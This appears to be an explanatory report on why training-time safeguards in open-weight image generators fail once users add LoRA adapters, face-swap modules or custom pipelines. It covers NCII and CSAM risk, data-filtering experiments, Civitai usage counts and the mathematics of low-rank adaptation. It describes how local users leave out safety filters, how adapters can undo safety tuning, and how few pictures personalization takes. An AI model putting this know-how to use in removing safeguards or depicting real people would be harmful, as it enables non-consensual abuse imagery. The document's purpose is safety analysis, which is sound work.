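# Why training-time safeguards fail when harmful capability arrives through inference-time add-ons

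## How an open image generator is put together and where its safeguards sit

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some developers run their generators only on their own servers. Others publish them with open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run or change the model on their own hardware. Before an open release, a careful developer tries to add training-time safeguards, which are protections built into the parameters by keeping unwanted pictures out of the training data or by tuning the model to withhold certain outputs.

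Users often attach add-ons to the base model, the model as its developer released it. An add-on may be a small file of learned changes, a separate model that transfers one person's face onto another picture, or a complete set of connected models that a stranger has assembled and posted online. The combination can produce pictures that the base model could not, and the developer who tested the base model never saw the combination.

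Much of the evidence concerns sexual abuse imagery. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult that someone produces or shares without that adult's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of someone under eighteen. It is never consensual, and some definitions include wholly synthetic images that depict no real child.

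### From a prompt to a picture

Most current generators contain three neural networks of very unequal size. In Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, the text encoder that converts the prompt into numbers is a language model with 7 billion parameters (Qwen Team, *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). The denoising network, which generates the image, has 20 billion. The autoencoder is far smaller, with an encoder of 54 million parameters that compresses images and a decoder of 73 million that expands them again.

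The denoising network works on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, rather than on its pixels. Qwen-Image's autoencoder shrinks each side of a picture eightfold and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining position. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, with three colour values each, holds about 3.1 million numbers, while its latent is a grid of 128 × 128 × 16, or about 262,000. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the autoencoder drops fine detail that the eye hardly registers but that would take a great deal of computation to process.

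Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an older open model, simpler than its successors. *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) describes the stages it would go through with a prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into fragments and assigns each one a number. The text encoder turns these numbers into a table, c, with 768 columns and 77 rows, one for each fragment position. The program then fills a latent, z, with random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so z starts as noise, with no bicycle in it.

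Now the denoising network takes in the noisy latent, the number t of the current step and the table c, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. It makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt (∅), and the program combines the two:

ε̂ = ε(z, t, ∅) + w · [ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. The guidance scale w multiplies that difference, so a larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. A scheduler, which is ordinary code with no learned parameters, then removes some of the estimated noise and passes the cleaner latent back to the network for another round. After the last round, the decoder expands the latent into the pixels of the bicycle picture.

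The same loop can edit an existing picture if the program starts from that picture's encoded form with noise added, so generation and editing are nearly one capability. Among newer models, the FLUX.2 family keeps the loop but uses rectified flow, in which the network estimates a direction from noise towards a picture. A few newer models do without the loop. One is an open model that NVIDIA released in November 2026, which builds a picture token by token and then decodes the tokens, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

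The pipeline is the program that loads these parts and runs them in order. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists five parts for the FLUX.2 pipeline: scheduler, autoencoder, text encoder, tokenizer and denoising network. Whoever runs the program chooses what to load for each part. Some developers design parts to be replaceable. In *Lens* (2026), a language model rewrites vague prompts into detailed ones before the generator receives them, and a user can replace that model without retraining anything else.

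### What the developer can see and refuse

A model can reach users as a download or through its developer's servers. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, released a 5.6-billion-parameter image generator both ways in October 2026. According to the company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), a compressed version that stores the weights as 8-bit integers runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. The company offers its newer FLUX 3.1 Image to the public through its own service, but businesses that want the weights must license them, according to *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026).

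A developer that runs an image generator on its own servers can read and refuse prompts, check finished pictures before sending them back, close accounts and fix the model quickly. OpenAI did most of this with DALL-E 2, which it launched in April 2022 and hosted itself. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures OpenAI reported: removal of sexual material from the training data, blocks on explicit prompts and celebrity names, a filter on finished pictures, verified registration, suspensions and continual updates.

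Nearly all of that ends once someone downloads the model. The page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* requires users to share contact information and accept a use policy before they can download the files. Mai and colleagues point out that such a gate can record who obtained a model but cannot enforce anything afterwards. The developer can only infer use from indirect signs, such as modified copies that turn up online. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) concedes that the company cannot fully withdraw all the copies if someone finds a weakness after release.

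Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights four months after DALL-E 2 came out. Models derived from Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making NCII, whereas Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make such imagery of particular people. This comparison does not isolate the effect of open weights, because the two models' training data also differed. Stability AI had trained on loosely filtered web data that contained pornography and CSAM.

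Closed access, which keeps the weights on a server, lets the operator refuse harmful requests but doesn't ensure that it will. In late December 2025, people used the editing feature of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make NCII, at a peak of up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

That operator need not be the developer. NVIDIA runs one of Black Forest Labs' open models as a hosted service for users, and it describes guardrails that act before and after the model. A host can therefore apply safeguards on its server even when a model's weights are open, but anyone who runs their own copy decides whether to use any.

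### Where each safeguard sits

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes unwanted material before the model can learn from it. Qwen-Image's developers filtered out sexual, violent and other offensive pictures in the first of seven filtering stages, while the model was still training on small images. Black Forest Labs filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, to exclude known CSAM. The company says it removes lawful pornography too because a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture.

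Refusal tuning and concept erasure come after the main training. Refusal tuning trains a model to decline requests that it may still be able to fulfil. Concept erasure aims to change the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept at all. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an image generator does not need to refuse in writing. When Black Forest Labs hired the testing firm Cinder to probe its FLUX.2 models, labellers noted whether the model had ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured the offending features. Any of these could come from a model that has lost the concept or from one that has learned to avoid it.

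All three of these safeguards end up in the weights, mainly those of the denoising network. The other two are outside the model's weights. A prompt filter screens the words before they reach the text encoder, and a safety checker, which is a separate classifier, screens the picture after the decoder has finished it. According to The Decoder's *flux 2 small brings ai image generation and editing*, the small FLUX.2 models were trained on filtered data and went through several rounds of safety tuning, and their repository includes filters for inputs and outputs. When a model runs on a company's server, a user can get past the filters only by fooling them, but on a home computer the filters are extra files that the user can leave out. Black Forest Labs' licences for its most capable open models require filters, but Kamachee and colleagues regard usage terms as effectively unenforceable once the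 weights are public.

An open release therefore depends on the safeguards in the weights, because only those are included in every copy of the model.

### What add-ons change

An adapter is a small, separate file of learned weight changes that the pipeline loads on top of the base model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. People can train an adapter from a few images on consumer hardware, as Mai and colleagues note, and share it without the base model. They generally do this openly, and some models are built for it. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* recommends the model for "fine-tuning, LoRA training, research, and custom pipelines", where fine-tuning means any further training on new examples.

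Face-swap and editing modules take a person's likeness from a picture the user supplies, whether or not the developer's training data included that person. A face-swap module transfers a face onto an existing image or video, while inpainting regenerates a chosen region of a picture and keeps the rest. Some base models now accept reference images without an add-on. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, accepts up to ten.

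A pipeline changes which parts run, and in what order. It can do so with every weight exactly as the developer shipped it.

Users can also combine these changes. Mai and colleagues describe a case in which investigators seize a device holding a general inpainting model and an adapter specialized to one individual. Neither is a generator of abuse imagery on its own, but together they can serve as one, so a developer could inspect either part carefully and find nothing to remove.

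### The gap between the test and the use

Write θ for the weights of the base model, and p(x | prompt; θ) for the probability that it produces picture x from a given prompt. A safety test draws samples from this distribution, over a long list of prompts, and counts how many fall in the set H of harmful pictures. Users draw from something else:

p(x | prompt, reference image; θ + Δθ)

Here Δθ is the change that an adapter makes, and the sampling happens inside a pipeline of the user's own. A low count in the test does not bound the rate of harm in use. To see why, let D be the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any one set of pictures (statisticians know it as total variation distance). Then

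(rate of H in use) ≤ (rate of H in the test) + D

and the developer knows only the first term on the right. The test would be reassuring if D were small. But people train adapters in order to make D large, at least for the subjects they care about; an adapter that left the outputs as they were would be useless. If Δθ may take any value, then θ + Δθ can equal the weights of a model of the same design that someone trained on exactly the material the developer filtered out. LoRA permits only a restricted family of changes, which narrows the possibilities without putting any useful ceiling on D.

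This does not prove that harm is easy to bring about, because the inequality does not specify how many pictures, how much skill or how much computing a harmful Δθ requires. A safeguard that fails to prevent such a change might still raise those requirements. These are empirical questions, and developers have published little that would answer them.

The FLUX.2 evaluation is among the more detailed that a developer has released. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, many of which included reference images as well as text. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models showed less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular open models, and that its tuning had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. These figures are informative for someone who uses a downloaded FLUX.2 model unaltered, but the company states that the evaluation "could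 not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or LoRA. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, which may be right, but the evaluation did not measure this.

Other developers have disclosed less. Kamachee and colleagues examined the published reports for ten popular open video generators, which are closely related to image generators, and found none that mentioned testing under fine-tuning. They argue that prompting a model and examining its outputs is a sound way to test a closed model, since its users can do nothing more than that. Users of an open model can do much more, including fine-tuning it.

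Image generation is unusually well suited to studying the gap because so many of the add-ons are public. People post them on hosting sites, which store and distribute models and adapters. Civitai, one of the largest, reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on its site in 2024. These sites also record download counts, sample pictures and the base model that each uploader declares, so researchers can count what people build and see which base models they use. However, Mai and colleagues warn that uploaders supply many of these details themselves and can falsify them. Researchers also lose track of files that move to private forums or messaging channels.

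## What filtering the training data removes and what it leaves

Data filtering starts with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a picture is to belong to an unwanted category. The developer picks a cut-off score, removes every picture that scores above it and trains the generator on the rest. For known CSAM, the developer can use a more exact method and compare a digital fingerprint of each file with those of confirmed abuse images. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods, along with lists of websites to avoid when collecting pictures.

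The cut-off is a compromise, because a strict one also removes harmless pictures. Stability AI screened the web images for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 with an adult-content filter from LAION, the group that compiled them. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter drastically reduced the number of people in the data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1, which it released within weeks.

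A better classifier would reduce such errors. But a classifier checks one picture at a time, and a generator can combine things it learned from different pictures.

### How permitted pictures combine into a forbidden one

Image generators are supposed to combine concepts. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of a chair shaped like an avocado, which a model can draw without having seen one. Kale and colleagues call this ability "concept fusion" when the result is harmful, as when a model trained on adult pornography and on ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. To test the idea with harmless stand-ins, they trained generators on photographs of blond people and photographs of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses. The models could still draw blond people in glasses. They also cite *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against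 Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), in which a model could still draw children in glasses after the researchers had removed 94 percent of the pictures of children from its training data.

A little probability shows why this is possible. Call the two attributes a and b, and suppose that an observer can recognise each of them in a picture x without reference to the other, so that p(a, b | x) = p(a | x) · p(b | x). Bayes' rule then gives

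p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) · p(x | b) / p(x)

No term on the right-hand side involves a picture labelled with both attributes, so a model can learn p(x | a) from one group of pictures and p(x | b) from another. The formula is an idealisation and doesn't guarantee that a neural network will use the information.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured when image generators can combine attributes they have not seen together. They trained small generators from scratch on simple coloured shapes and withheld some pairings of colour and shape. When each shape had appeared in only two colours on average, the models drew about 40 percent of the withheld pairings correctly. With six or more colours per shape, they drew all of them correctly. Some other pairs of attributes combined badly, notably shape and the number of objects. The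 models also did poorly outside the range they had seen. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to about 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above.

If the results for coloured shapes also hold for photographs, removing a forbidden combination from the training data would do little while many examples of its components remain. Removing one component entirely should work better, because the model then has to extrapolate. Black Forest Labs gives a similar reason for excluding lawful pornography. Stability AI made the same choice for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic ones.

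Developers cannot directly check whether filtering works for CSAM, because generating such material on purpose is illegal in the United States, even for a test. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9 percent of CSAM images from the training data would stop a model from learning the concept.

### A controlled test of filtering

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on sets of pictures with different amounts of unsafe material. Friedrich is at both Black Forest Labs and the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Black Forest Labs supplied some of the computing power. The company relies on filtering for its own models, so it has an interest in the findings, though several of them are awkward for it.

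The base collection held 7.94 million synthetic pictures from three public datasets. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent, in nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm. The researchers raised the share of unsafe pictures in some training sets by repeating the flagged pictures or placing them in a smaller set. Each trained model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

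| Pictures in the training set | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe share of training set | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. The first 1.2 percent added four points, while going from 5 to 9.6 percent added less than one.

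Chance in training matters too. The researchers retrained the 0% and 1.2% models with four more random seeds each. The average rate ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent for the filtered models and from 21.6 to 22.0 percent for the unfiltered ones. The order holds, then, but the benefit of filtering could be anywhere from about two points to seven. (In the published grid of results the first row and the first column are identical, which looks like a copying slip, so the exact averages deserve some caution.)

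The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data seems to matter more than their number, at least in sets of a million or more. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6 percent unsafe outputs in a set of 7.94 million pictures and 26.2 percent in a set of one million. When 1.2 percent of the pictures were unsafe in both sets, the results were statistically indistinguishable, even though the larger set contained eight times as many unsafe pictures. The set of 100,000 did somewhat worse, perhaps because it was less varied.

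Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 pictures at a time, or 25.6 million pictures counting repeats. Each unsafe picture came up about three times in training on the large set and about 26 times on the small set. Because the number of steps was fixed, a higher proportion of unsafe pictures also meant training on unsafe pictures more often. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model for twice as long on a set with 0.6 percent unsafe pictures. Its rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, whereas doubling the proportion added 1.6 points. This supports their reading, though it rests on a single training run.

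With harmless prompts, roughly 1 percent of every model's pictures were unsafe, whatever it had trained on. Filtering made a difference only with adversarial prompts, so a developer who tested only everyday requests would see no benefit. Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering cut the unsafe share of adversarial outputs by about ten points, from 28.2 to 18.3 percent, or roughly a third. That compares the filtered set with one they had enriched to 5 percent unsafe pictures. Compared with the original collection, which contained 1.2 percent, filtering lowered the rate from 22.8 to 18.3 percent, or about a fifth.

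A model trained without any flagged pictures still produced unsafe ones 16.6 percent of the time. The filter might have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers ran three more classifiers over the training set and kept only the pictures that all four labeled safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the set, but the share of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6 percent.

The training pictures were also synthetic, but that evidently did not cause the floor. A model trained on 1.49 million real web pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe did worse, at 23.1 percent. The reason for the increase is unclear, because the real pictures also differed from the synthetic ones in number and subject.

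The text encoder was another possible source of unsafe content, since it was pretrained and could already represent unsafe ideas. The researchers replaced it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, and the rate fell to 9.6 percent. Ordinary CLIP, which lacks that training, gave 14.7 percent, so about five points of the seven-point drop came from the safety training and the rest from the change of encoder. Subtracting the direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones in the original encoder did not lower the rate, so the unsafe content was not confined to one easily removed feature.

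Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the denoising network composes unsafe pictures out of individually safe ones. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not trace any unsafe output to its components, but the conclusion fits the experiments with glasses and coloured shapes. The measured unsafe rate that remains after filtering also depends on the classifier. The four classifiers gave the same filtered model rates from 9.2 to 19.3 percent, although all of them gave it a lower rate than the unfiltered one.

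"Unsafe" is a broad label here, and most of the unsafe outputs that remain after filtering are not sexual. Nudity and sexual content together made up 5.1 percent of all outputs from the filtered model and 7.7 percent from the model with 1.2 percent contamination. Filtering cut these two categories by about a third, more than it cut unsafe outputs overall. Weapons accounted for 37.5 percent of the flagged training images, but their share of the outputs was only 0.8 points higher in the model with 9.6 percent contamination than in the model with none. The study did not cover CSAM or NCII, and the researchers warn against treating its rates as evidence about illegal content.

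Filtering did not measurably harm image quality on standard metrics. *Pristine Models* (2026) argues that removing a picture with an unwanted concept also removes useful visual information that the model then never learns. It proposes training on everything while encouraging the network to store the unwanted concepts in a removable component. Both can be right, because losing 1.2 percent of a collection is unlikely to show up in an average quality score, while Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost a large part of its training images of people.

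The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had called safe. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The rates of the other large-set models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so filtering still lowered the unsafe rate, but by less than before. The original schedule was extreme, with about 1,600 passes over the same pictures. When the researchers repeated it on different hardware with the SafeCLIP model, that model produced artefacts that triggered the classifier. A run one-twentieth as long gave the same 8.7-point rise with the default encoder.

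Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, including when depicting unsafe subjects. If so, someone who only wants prettier pictures can unintentionally undo much of a developer's filtering. The study did not test deliberate fine-tuning on unsafe pictures.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The models people chose to build provide a different kind of evidence. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that users derived from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1.x on loosely filtered data and version 2.x on data filtered for adult content. It did not disclose how it treated such content in SDXL, the successor it released in July 2023. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

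| Version | Sexual-content models | Ratio to other models | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images showed the same pattern, with at least 179,345 hits for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use, but they say architecture or community preferences may also have contributed, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the filter.

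Besides filtering the training data, version 2.x changed the text encoder, and many prompts that had worked with the old one stopped working. Users also found it harder to depict celebrities or imitate particular artists. Fortune reported that Mostaque attributed this to the way the model encoded its data. These changes would have put some people off even without the filter. But a new architecture alone does not keep users away, since SDXL had one too and people built tens of thousands of models on it.

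The number of sexual-content models fell by a factor of about 200 between 1.x and 2.x, but the number of other models also fell by a factor of about 80, so most of the drop reflects how few people built on 2.x at all. The ratio of sexual-content models to other models adjusts for this. That ratio was about 2.5 times as high for 1.x as for 2.x, and about 3.5 times as high for SDXL as for 2.x. These differences are still large, but much smaller than the 200-fold drop in the raw count.

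This correction may go too far, because the filter was one reason 2.0 was unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model less useful for innocent portraits. Some of the harmless models are therefore missing because of the filtering, but we cannot tell from the counts how many.

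Version 1.x also remained available. Anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using it with the add-ons others had already made for it, since an adapter trained for one model generally does not work on another with a different architecture. According to The Decoder, Mostaque told critics that users could fine-tune 2.x on sexual content. Few seem to have done so, but most had no need to. The filter also did not remove the ability entirely. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* notes that later research showed 2.x models could still generate explicit pictures.

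As a reversal of the experiment, the return of sexual content with SDXL is weaker evidence than it appears. Kamachee and colleagues inferred from user complaints and later usage that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual material, so the usage cannot also serve as independent proof that the training data caused the return.

The comparison is good evidence that people avoid a filtered model when an unfiltered one is available, but it shows little about how hard the filtered model would be to adapt if they had no alternative. Kamachee and colleagues argue, however, that extra work deters many casual users even when they could do it.

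### Missing facts and missing images

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning a filtered language model withstands. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material on certain biology topics, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They flagged documents containing two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the total. A small classifier could then identify harmless documents to keep, but in the strictest version the researchers removed every flagged document. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

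The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). This took some 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance. In earlier work, safeguards that developers add after the main training typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. In *No Safe Dose*, by contrast, image models produced unsafe pictures more often after fine-tuning on safe ones.

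Filtering did not stop the models from using information that a user supplied. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models performed well because they could still read and use facts that had been kept out of their training. A further safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, prevented them from using the abstracts. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

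O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up anywhere. They did not study images, but nudity and violence in images seem to fall between the two.

A model cannot combine other facts about viruses to work out which mutation makes one spread more easily, but it may well be able to work out much of a picture it has never seen from skin, poses and lighting it has seen elsewhere. The picture also only has to look convincing, whereas an incorrect step can ruin a laboratory procedure.

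Examples are also easier to find for nude images than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot of fine-tuning in absolute terms, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The biology texts and tests they used were part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Finding pictures of naked adults takes no expertise, and a user who wants to depict a particular person can supply a photograph, much as the researchers supplied the abstracts.

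Some evidence, however, suggests that filtering can be effective. The models that Sethi and colleagues studied could recombine what they had learned but could not go far beyond it, so a truly unfamiliar visual detail may be as hard for a model to infer as an unfamiliar fact. In *No Safe Dose*, nudity and sexual content tracked the share of unsafe training pictures more closely than any other category, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. Friedrich and colleagues think this is because a model must be trained on images of nudity to produce it, whereas whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. Filtering may therefore be most effective for the material that causes most concern here.

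The two sets of experiments are hard to compare directly because one used multiple-choice questions and a deliberate attempt to restore what was missing, while the other used an image classifier and fine-tuning that was not aimed at anything unsafe. A closer comparison would fine-tune a filtered image model on the missing concept and count the pictures and steps needed to learn it.

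## Low-rank adapters and how a small file adds a missing concept

People who want an image model to draw something its developer left out usually train an adapter, typically with LoRA, rather than retraining the whole model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that an adapter for depicting one particular person can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Restoring a whole concept that the developer filtered out is a different task, and a small file might not be enough.

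### A weight change stored in two thin matrices

Most of a network's parameters are entries in matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers, x, multiplies it by a weight matrix, W, and passes on the result, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry of W, so it produces a new file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W as it is and learning a separate correction of a restricted form:

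W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the program can add the two. We call r the rank, and the constant α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

To see what the restriction means, call the rows of A a₁ to aᵣ and the columns of B b₁ to bᵣ. Then

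BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

Each a measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and the layer adds the matching b to its output in proportion to that strength. A rank-16 adapter can make 16 such independent adjustments in each matrix it covers.

A 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, a realistic size for a large image model, has 9,437,184 entries. At rank 16, A and B have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together, about 1 percent as many. Hu and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They adapted only some of its matrices, at rank 4, which shrank the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. An adapter with 4.7 million parameters roughly equalled full fine-tuning on one of three language tests and beat it on the other two.

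Because the correction is simply added to W, a user can merge it before running the model, subtract it later to recover W, and then add a different one. The merged model runs as fast as the original. A user can also add two adapters at once, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, ignoring scaling. The addition always works when the shapes match, but the pictures may not combine both concepts well, because the adapters were trained separately. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* notes that it remains difficult to put two personalized subjects, such as a particular cat and a particular dog, into one picture. An adapter corrects one particular W, so it often works on close variants of that model but not on unrelated ones.

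*LoRAShield* (2025) warns that people can download other people's harmless adapters from sharing sites, including adapters for personal portraits, and use them to make defamatory or political images. It proposes that the sites edit the adapters to block such uses.

### What the base model can limit

The formula does not restrict BA to changes that preserve the safeguards in W. Suppose a developer's safety tuning changed the original weights W₀ by S, so that the released matrix is W₀ + S. An adapter with (α/r)BA = −S would restore W₀ exactly, and such an adapter exists whenever the rank of S is r or less. Data filtering leaves no S to cancel, so an adapter for a filtered model has to supply what the training data lacked. It is less obvious that a small file can do this.

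Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that, under mild conditions, low-rank adapters of high enough rank can turn any frozen network into a chosen target network. For two transformers of the same size (many recent image generators are transformers), a rank of half the model's width is sufficient. With a width of 3,072, the adapter matrices A and B at rank 1,536 together hold 9,437,184 numbers, as many as the original weight matrix W. Under the theorem's conditions, then, no choice of frozen weights can block every adapter, but the theorem does not guarantee that a small file can add the missing concept.

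At lower ranks, the result depends on how far apart the two networks are. The simplest case that Zeng and Lee treat is a chain of L linear layers with an adapter of rank R on each. If E is the difference between the target and the frozen network, then

smallest possible error = σₙ(E), where n = RL + 1

Here σₙ(E) is the nth largest singular value of E, roughly the size of the nth largest independent component of the difference. The adapters can remove the RL largest components, and the size of the next one sets the error. Filtering would help if it made the difference large in very many directions, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does. Nor does it show that training on a limited set of pictures will find the best adapter, since it concerns only whether one exists.

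Hu and colleagues found some evidence that small adapters mostly strengthen what a model has already learned. In one layer of GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter amplified directions that the original weights contained but did not emphasize by a factor of more than 20. At rank 64, the factor was only about two. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of adapting a model to a language it was not trained on. A concept filtered out of the training data might likewise need a higher rank, or it might consist mostly of parts that the model can already draw.

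### Adding one subject

In personalization, the model already has nearly everything it needs. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned image generators on three to five pictures of a single subject, such as somebody's dog, and labelled each picture with a rare identifier followed by the class name, as in "a [V] dog". The model could then use what it had learned about dogs in general and had to learn only what distinguished this one.

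In the notation used earlier for the denoising network, the method minimizes the average of

‖n − ε(z, t, c₁)‖² + λ‖n′ − ε(z′, t′, c₂)‖²

In the first term, z is a noisy picture of the subject, n is the noise added to it, and c₁ is the encoded label with the identifier. The term is small when the network estimates that noise correctly. The second term does the same for pictures of ordinary dogs, which the base model generates, with a label c₂ that names only the class. λ sets the weight of this second term. Ruiz and colleagues found that without it, the model slowly forgets how to draw other dogs, and the new pictures tend to repeat the poses in the few originals.

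The original method changes all the layers, but people can apply the same idea to a LoRA adapter. Hawkins and colleagues found that most adapted models of real people were LoRAs. Ruiz and colleagues tested the original method on 30 subjects, all objects or animals. Raters judged its results closer to the subject than an earlier method's in 68 percent of comparisons, and favored the earlier method in 22 percent.

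Personalization depends heavily on the class. When Ruiz and colleagues used the wrong class name or none, training took longer and the results were worse. A general concept such as "dog" has no single appearance, so an adapter that adds it must capture both what the examples share and how they vary. That would probably take more pictures, and perhaps a higher rank, than adding an individual. Filtering the training data gives individuals little protection. If a developer removes every picture of an actor, a user can still add the actor back with a few photographs, as long as the model can draw faces.

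### Difficulty as a game

Child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested how well this filtering works before and after someone adapts the model.

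They define security as a game between a developer and an adversary. The adversary may adapt the model or leave it unchanged, then requests a picture, and wins if the picture shows what the adversary wanted. Let r be the chance of winning with one query. The chance of at least one win in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and Q is the smallest n that raises this to a chosen level. For 95 percent,

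Q = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up

A success rate of 0.25 gives 10.4, so the adversary needs 11 tries. A rate of 0.5 gives 4.3, or 5 tries.

In *Pristine Models*, a model trained on 12 million captioned pictures drew restricted concepts, such as weapons and cartoon characters, 56.4 percent of the time when prompts asked for them. Training only on the permitted pictures cut this to 5.9 percent. By the formula, Q would rise from 4 to 50 if every request had the same chance of success. A user with a graphics processor can generate a picture in seconds, so fifty tries would still take only minutes. The main experiments did not test how fine-tuning would change the lower rate.

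Creţu and colleagues therefore turn the number of queries into a cost in time. A defence works against a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂·Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time to generate and check one picture, and t_max is a period that the developer considers long enough, for example 20 years. Someone who uses the model as it is has a t₁ of zero, so a closed model's defence has to make Q very large. For open models, Creţu and colleagues argue that developers should aim to bring t₁ close to t_max, so that adapting the model successfully would take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

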